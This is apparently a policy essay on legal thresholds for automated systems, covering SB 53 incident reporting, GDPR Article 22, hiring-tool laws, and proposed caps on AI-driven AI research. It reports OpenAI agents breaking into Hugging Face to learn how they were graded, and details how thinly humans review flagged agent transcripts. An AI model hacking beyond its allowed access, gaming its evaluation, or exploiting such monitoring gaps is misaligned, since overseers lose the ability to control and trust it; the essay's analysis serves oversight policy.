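In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents did this during an evaluation to find out how OpenAI was grading them. It was the most prominent loss of control over AI to date, yet it seems to have fallen outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules. Press accounts attribute this to the law's harm threshold, while McCandlish pointed to its compute threshold.

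SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up its parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
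4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Accounts of the attack describe no deaths or injuries and no damage close to a billion dollars, which rules out every category except deception. That category might apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability rather than trying to provoke deception, so the exception for evaluations may not cover the attack. But the company could argue that getting past a technical barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it, or that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

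The compute threshold could also exclude the attack, because all four categories cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) names the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, but does not give the training compute for either. McCandlish's figures do not show that OpenAI's models were below the threshold, because they concern Claude models and he works for one of OpenAI's competitors.

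The harm requirement is therefore the better-supported explanation, and it would exclude the attack from the loss-of-control category regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. California's response also supports this explanation. In September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. In it, he told experts to consider making companies report a wider range of loss-of-control events, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

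The experts' advice went into a November state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that companies report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The governor's summary of the report also proposes shutdown powers and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement, but does not mention changing the compute threshold (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, 2026).

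Lowering the compute line to 10²⁵ would not by itself have made the attack reportable as a loss of control, because it injured nobody. Removing the injury requirement would have been enough only if OpenAI's models were above the line. To be sure of covering a similar attack by a more efficient model, legislators would have to change both the compute line and the injury requirement.

SB 53 was somewhat relevant to the attack, since it already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight while the company uses it internally. In August OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he succeeds, more general law will have covered conduct that the reporting rule missed.

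### A yearly review of the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the law still covers the developers and models at the frontier of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the choice of companies to cover as one of the main decisions California faces in implementing the law. When the department recommends a definition, it must consider whether developers can tell before they train or release a model if the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether people outside the company can verify the result.

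| Possible measure | Known in advance? | Simple to apply? | Verifiable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, but later training can push a model over the line | Yes for one run, less so after distillation | Only with records from the developer or its cloud provider |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No, the model has to exist first | No | Yes, if auditors have access |
| Revenue in the previous year | Yes | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts |
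| Yearly spending on AI research | Mostly, from the company's budget | Fairly, if accounts separate it from other spending | Yes, with audited accounts |

Training compute does well on the first two tests and less well on the third. Legislators and the public learned from McCandlish that most of the year's Claude models were below the line, which suggests that outsiders could not easily have worked this out themselves. Requiring developers to tell regulators the training compute of every major model, including those just below the line, would make the definition easier to verify and provide the data needed to study bunching.

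Revenue passes all three tests more easily than compute, but it is almost no guide to what a model can do. Those tests measure how easily people can apply a definition, and the department has to judge separately whether the definition still identifies dangerous models. For that it needs evidence from capability tests, even if they would make a poor legal threshold. If models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP now have the abilities that worried legislators in models above 10²⁶, the department would have a reason to recommend a lower threshold and could use the same evidence to estimate roughly how far to lower it.

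The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted 10²⁵, California would have a legal reason to consider the same number, apart from any evidence about the models.

However, the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, so moving the compute line requires a new act. This makes it harder for an official to weaken the rule quietly, but the line can go out of date while a bill waits in committee. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, after a one-year delay developers could reach the same abilities with a third of the compute.

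## Laws that forbid decisions made by machine alone

Compute thresholds sort AI models by how much computation was used to train them. Other laws limit the decision authority of automated systems in use, meaning their power to commit an organisation or affect a person without anybody's prior approval. These limits depend on how much a human takes part in each decision, which is also a matter of degree. It can range from nobody looking at the case, to a manager clicking "approve" on a list of names, to a manager studying the whole file.

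Such laws are older than modern AI. In 1978 France barred its courts from judging people's behaviour on the basis of an automated personality profile, and in 1995 a European directive extended the idea to companies and public bodies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive's rule in May 2018.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent,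 it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts under Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", which puts the line at zero human involvement and would let a bank escape the article by paying one employee to approve thousands of refusals unread. Such formal human approval of a machine's output without independent judgement is called rubber-stamping. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about Uber, which had blocked several drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions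 as automated.

This reading makes Article 22 harder to avoid, but it also replaces a clear line with a question of degree. An employee who spends two minutes on each file and overturns one decision in two hundred might be reviewing an accurate system properly or a poor one carelessly, and the guidelines contain no number that would distinguish the two.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Two companies can also divide a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. She then asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the details and weights secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

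If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given her a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court said a narrower reading would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

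The court would not let two companies avoid the rule by splitting a decision between them, much as banks must add together one customer's cash deposits.

The legal status of a score therefore depends on how lenders behave. The outcome rested on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses 97 per cent of applicants with a poor score, while another, which also reads their bank statements, refuses 60 per cent. The score would probably be a decision for the first bank but perhaps not for the second, although SCHUFA did the same work for both. The CJEU did not say what percentage would be enough.

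Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024), in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, expect the judgment to affect other industries. Software that ranks job applicants is a likely example. If a manager nearly always interviews the top ten people on the list, the ranking in effect determines who gets an interview.

### Britain's test and the EU's proposal

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The test is roughly the same as the one in the earlier European guidelines,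 but it is now in statute.

The larger change is that British organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the person, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Crossing the line therefore adds fewer duties than in the EU, and a company has less to gain by pretending that somebody reviewed the case. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they can move the line without a new Act.

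The European Commission proposed its own amendment in November 2025. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a lender that relies on this exception may have to explain why its staff could not have done the work. The proposal would keep the word "solely" as the threshold but widen the contract exception, so more companies could make decisions by machine alone. The European Parliament and the member states need to agree to it.

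### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), the "No Robo Bosses Act", deals with one kind of decision. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not "rely solely on an ADS" when they discipline or dismiss somebody. An ADS, or automated decision system, is software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. The law adds a second line at "primarily":

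| How far the employer relies on the system | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primarily | A human must corroborate the decision; the employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data |
| Less than primarily | No human review or notice |

A reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or with other material, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described an earlier version of the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the final text allows a check that is not independent. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker for scanning too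 few parcels, but her scanner was broken for half the week. A manager who consults only the scan log will find that it agrees with the system, whereas one who talks to the worker's supervisor will probably learn about the scanner.

The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. The business group CalChamber opposed the bill partly because of such undefined standards, according to Mondaq. The law does make violations easier for workers to prove, because once somebody shows that an employer used an ADS to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employer that believes it relied on the system only a little sends no notice, so the worker may never learn there was anything to challenge.

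Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools (ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026)). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and would have protected independent contractors (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). An early version of SB 947 let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right (bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026)). Enforcement now falls to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

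The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120, so the penalty alone deters an employer motivated purely by money only when the chance of paying it exceeds 24 per cent. A court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes the risk larger for an employer who skips reviews routinely.

### New York employers and the scope of Local Law 144

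New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring and promotion decisions but does not forbid them. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for these decisions to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race every year, to publish a summary of the audit, and to notify candidates. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much the employer relies on it. Researchers and state auditors have both examined how employers responded, and no other law of this kind offers better evidence of avoidance.

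The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's score or ranking and nothing else.
2. The employer gives the score more weight than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's decision.

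An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally therefore does not owe an audit, but one that gives the score 51 per cent of the weight does, even if both use the same software. Few managers could say which case describes them, and an outsider cannot check. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

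For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

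Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice. These numbers are surprisingly low, since surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but we cannot tell from them how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit or notice might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the audit deep in its website, or sent notices only to people who applied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell why an audit or notice is missing.

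Employers' replies suggest that the definition explains a good deal. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which complies with the law rather than avoiding it.

Some employers may also hide audits with bad results. The audits report an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 allows any ratio, but publishing a low one gives lawyers evidence for a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.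 Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

Nobody can tell from this how many employers changed the weight they gave a score, or just described it differently, to stay outside the law. French firms near 50 employees similarly reported their own headcounts and had an interest in the answer, but payroll records gave researchers a second count. New York has no second record of how a manager weighed a score.

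The city did little to find out. Enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported on the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and staff misrouted 75 per cent of the calls. The department had checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would show what a tool produces, but not how much attention a manager gives it. Through *Local Law 25* (2026), the city council has since ordered a study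 of how these tools affect employees.

### When is a monitored car autonomous?

Car companies have had the same argument with regulators about a human behind the wheel. California's vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Companies that test it on public roads need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and must report collisions and times when the test driver had to take over.

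In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that the permit rule did not apply because an engineer sat at the wheel and monitored the car throughout, which made it no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot. The California DMV answered that a car's autonomy depends on what its technology can do, even if somebody is monitoring it. The state's testing rules already required a human driver in the car, so by Uber's reasoning none of the 20 companies that had obtained permits would have needed one.

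A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of the 16 cars and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber accepted a California permit the following March. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the test driver had been looking at her phone during the trip. Uber gave up testing in California and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. It now offers rides in self-driving cars from partners such as Waymo, and no longer argues that a prototype with a human monitor is an ordinary car.

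Tesla has made a similar argument with more success. It told the DMV in 2020 that its Full Self-Driving software for city streets was a driver-assistance system because the driver must supervise it constantly. The industry classes such systems as Level 2 automation, and California's testing rules apply only to Level 3 and above. Owners can therefore use the software on public roads without a testing permit, and Tesla does not have to report how often they take over. In 2022 the DMV said it was reconsidering whether the software should be exempt from the rules.

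The DMV's main case against Tesla, however, has been about advertising. The DMV accused the company of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" to suggest that the cars could drive themselves when they could not. An administrative judge agreed in December 2025. Tesla avoided a suspension of its dealer's licence by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, then went to court in early 2026 to overturn the finding. It sells the software as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Both sides thus describe the software in customers' cars as needing a driver's supervision, but they disagree about whether Tesla misled buyers.

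Tesla has a better claim than Uber had, because it sells a product for drivers to supervise, while Uber was testing a prototype that it meant to run without a driver. But as the software improves, the human supervision that justifies a legal classification can weaken while the classification stays the same. A driver whose car needs help once every ten miles has reason to watch the road, but few people will keep watching if it needs help only once every 10,000 miles, even though the manual may still require it.

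### Do reviewers correct the machine?

The test driver in Tempe failed at supervising an automated system, a job that lawmakers routinely assign to people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, because people often fail to notice a system's mistakes and sometimes override the system when it is right. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and lets the agency or the supplier later blame the employee who approved the result.

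Experiments with professionals support the first part of his argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

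Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among job candidates of different races. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in about 90 per cent of cases. These were online volunteers with no stake in the result, and managers choosing their own colleagues might be more careful. In a European Commission study by Gaudeul and colleagues, also published in 2025, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

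An insurer's records suggest that human review can be minimal under commercial pressure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is not long enough to open a patient's file. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100. Cigna called the report misleading and said that the software sped up payment for routine procedures after patients had received them.

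The evidence on AI agents is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Users may have been rubber-stamping, or most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic responded by having a second AI model screen the requests, so that the agent interrupts people less often. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. These figures cover customers, whereas inside AI companies humans review only a small part of what agents do.

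Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had evidence of their own, because they had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's history. The people in the hiring experiment had little more than short descriptions of the candidates.

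The difference between the studies suggests that reviewers need information from outside the system, so the scan log in the warehouse example is a poor basis for review. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do harm when the AI was better. As systems improve, reviewers may therefore be less likely to add anything by second-guessing individual decisions.

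Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

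### How to make review real

Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the system as proposed. The public could then object. Under SB 947, an employer needs a human to corroborate each decision, but does not have to justify using an algorithm or show beforehand that its managers can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

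Organisations can also require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that the machine cannot influence it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the system only explained its suggestions, but they liked these designs least. Employers with many cases to review are likely to dislike them too, because these designs take up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

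A third method is to test reviewers with planted errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of harmless bags. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 real recommendations a month, of which 50 are wrong, and the employer mixes in another 100 that it knows to be wrong. If he rejects 30 of the planted ones, he is probably catching about 30 per cent of the real errors too, give or take nine percentage points, and letting about 35 bad decisions through each month. The employer must make the planted cases resemble the real mistakes and cancel them before anyone loses a job.

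Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine is easier than planting errors, but less informative. A reviewer who overrules it in 1 per cent of cases is doing well if it is wrong in 1 per cent, but badly if it is wrong in 10 per cent. A regulator that required a minimum override rate of, say, 5 per cent would also give employers a new threshold to game, since a manager could reach it by reversing decisions at random. Results on planted errors are harder to fake, as long as the reviewer does not know which cases contain them. They would also give a labour inspector or a court better evidence than the manager's word of whether a human took part in the decision.

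## Proposed limits on AI that develops AI

AI companies increasingly use AI agents to build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But companies can hand over the work gradually, and no single step clearly marks when people stop being in charge.

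Legislators, researchers and companies have proposed several limits on AI that develops AI. Some want a legal cap on automated research, and others want companies to list the decisions that only people may make. Anthropic has also set thresholds for itself. All of these limits would apply to work inside companies, where a regulator or journalist may be unable to tell whether anyone has crossed them.

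### A scale from AL0 to AL5

Researchers writing for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, proposed measuring the automation of AI research and development (R&D) on a six-level scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe its upper levels:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
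| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Direct the work closely, make the judgement calls and join the parts together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Most of the task, starting from a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 | The whole task, with full autonomy | Nothing |

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. At least 64 per cent was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

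Anthropic's own models made these ratings. A steady bias would affect both months' figures, so it is unlikely to explain such a large rise. A change in how the models rated the work could explain it. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people, or another company's model, rate a sample of the same tasks.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also unclear. A researcher who gives an agent one instruction an hour might be directing it closely or supervising it. New York employers similarly had to judge how much weight they gave a hiring score. If a law attached duties to AL4, companies would have reason to describe doubtful cases as AL3.

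An average can also hide areas where people are no longer closely involved. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks might be spread evenly, with people closely involved in every line. Or AI might lead every task in two lines and six tasks in a third. The company would report 26 per cent in both cases, but in the second, AI would run two lines of research almost from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

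### Why the last human steps are the most expensive

Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are waiting. The gain from cutting the wait is:

speed-up = 100 ÷ (20 + hours of waiting left)

| Hours of waiting left | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.7 |
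| 20 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 5 |

Removing the first 40 hours of waiting makes the project about two-thirds faster, while removing the last 20 doubles its speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Real gains would be smaller, because an engineer may have several sessions open and some of the idle ones delay nothing. But the general result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep people involved, because the closer a company gets to full automation, the more it gains by removing the next person and the more it loses to a rival that has already done so.

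### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether governments or developers should set "red lines" for AI that develops AI, which they defined as limits that should trigger a major response if crossed. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

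Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on red lines. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Current and former employees of the leading companies expressed doubts about red lines, as did both of the nonprofit researchers, whose employers would not have to obey those lines.

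One of those two, a forecaster, put the main objection most clearly: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" would address what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. A limit based on a test score would be easy to measure, but a harmless model might score above it and a dangerous one below it.

A red line based on the amount of code an AI writes would probably have triggered a big response too early. A professor in the study said that a model able to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be an important milestone. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to Pistillo and colleagues, yet people still set the overall direction of research and approved the major decisions.

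Other participants worried about timing and enforcement. A former employee of a leading company said that a line set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A current employee expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare".

Another former employee described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". He was pointing out a trade-off, and Field and colleagues do not list him as a supporter, but supporters can find a good answer in his remark. An age limit of 18 is also a poor measure of maturity, and people accept it because anybody can check a birth date. A company that wants to continue can argue for months about whether its research has become "autonomous", but it has much less room to argue about a number, provided that people outside the company can see the number too.

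The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many accept them. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

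### California's proposed cap

California's November 2026 report on AI safety recommends a legal limit. The Governor describes it as a power to cap the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. A few days earlier, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to respond to this problem after passing SB 53.

The cap would have to apply to something measurable. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could then restrict that computing power if the work carried a catastrophic risk, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Pistillo and colleagues write that the state report also recommends making companies disclose automation levels,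 much as Anthropic has done voluntarily.

The governor is asking for the power to set a cap rather than a particular number. Legislators would have to decide who holds that power and what scale the cap uses. They could leave the number to an agency, as Congress left the cash-reporting threshold to the Treasury. But California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53, so they may not want to give an official the power to set a cap.

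The choice of what to measure matters more than the number. Under the governor's definition, a company could avoid the law by having one employee approve each new model's design, because that would count as human input. European courts and regulators faced the same tactic when companies claimed that their decisions were not "solely" automated. A limit on computing power avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether a person was involved.

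None of this is law yet, though legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and a power to shut models down, but he does not mention the cap in the statement CalMatters quotes.

The proposed shutdown power could act as a standard that backs up the cap. According to UA.News, officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. This would let them act against a company that had stayed under the cap, but they would need to know what was happening inside the company.

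### Checking a cap from computing records

Outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are working on, so they would need the company's records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job and publish the totals by category. In their illustration, research to make models more capable normally takes 66 per cent of a company's computing power. Under a slowdown, it takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

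They concede that the basic version of this scheme would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with more checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but nobody has yet run such a system under real pressure. Even if the estimate is right, regulators would have to allow for the error, as British police do with speed cameras, and companies would soon learn the size of the allowance.

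Relabelling capabilities research as safety research would be harder to detect than missing chips. Dean and Larsen suggest how to separate capabilities research from other research, but many projects serve both purposes. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, but it would also make the model a better research assistant. A company near its cap would have an incentive to classify such a project as safety work.

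California's measure would add another difficulty because it concerns automated research. Suppose an agent uses a small amount of computing power to plan an experiment that uses a thousand times as much. If the cap counts only the agent's computing power, the company could automate most of its research and use very little of its allowance. If the cap also counts the experiment's computing power, almost all of Anthropic's research might count towards it, since AI does a large part of more than 90 per cent of the work.

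Limiting computing power is still reasonable. Participants in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews named it as a possible constraint on automated research, and a company cannot test many ideas without it. But, as with limits on training compute, a fixed limit would allow more progress each year as methods improved.

The auditors also need to be independent. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues. The state report suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

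### Decisions that only people may make

Apollo's report calls the transfer of AI research from people to agents "handoff" and divides it into three parts. Execution means doing the work, such as writing code or preparing training data. Review means checking that work and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Decision-making means choosing what to research and authorising steps that would be costly or hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues think the companies have nearly finished handing over execution and are quickly handing over review. Senior staff still make the most important decisions.

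Their figures on review are striking. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work at Anthropic each week, and people read about 50 of them. The share of all transcripts that people read follows from how often the monitors raise a flag:

1. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand.
2. The total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week.
3. Fifty out of that total is between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent.

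For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of agents' internal coding sessions reached a human reviewer. Neither company published these percentages, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. They also count only dedicated safety review, so they may leave out checks that engineers make while using an agent.

Reading only a tiny percentage of transcripts does not necessarily make review bad, since most are probably harmless and reading more at random would catch little. The absolute number reviewed is more worrying. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. A company would surely add reviewers in an emergency, but it would have to find them quickly.

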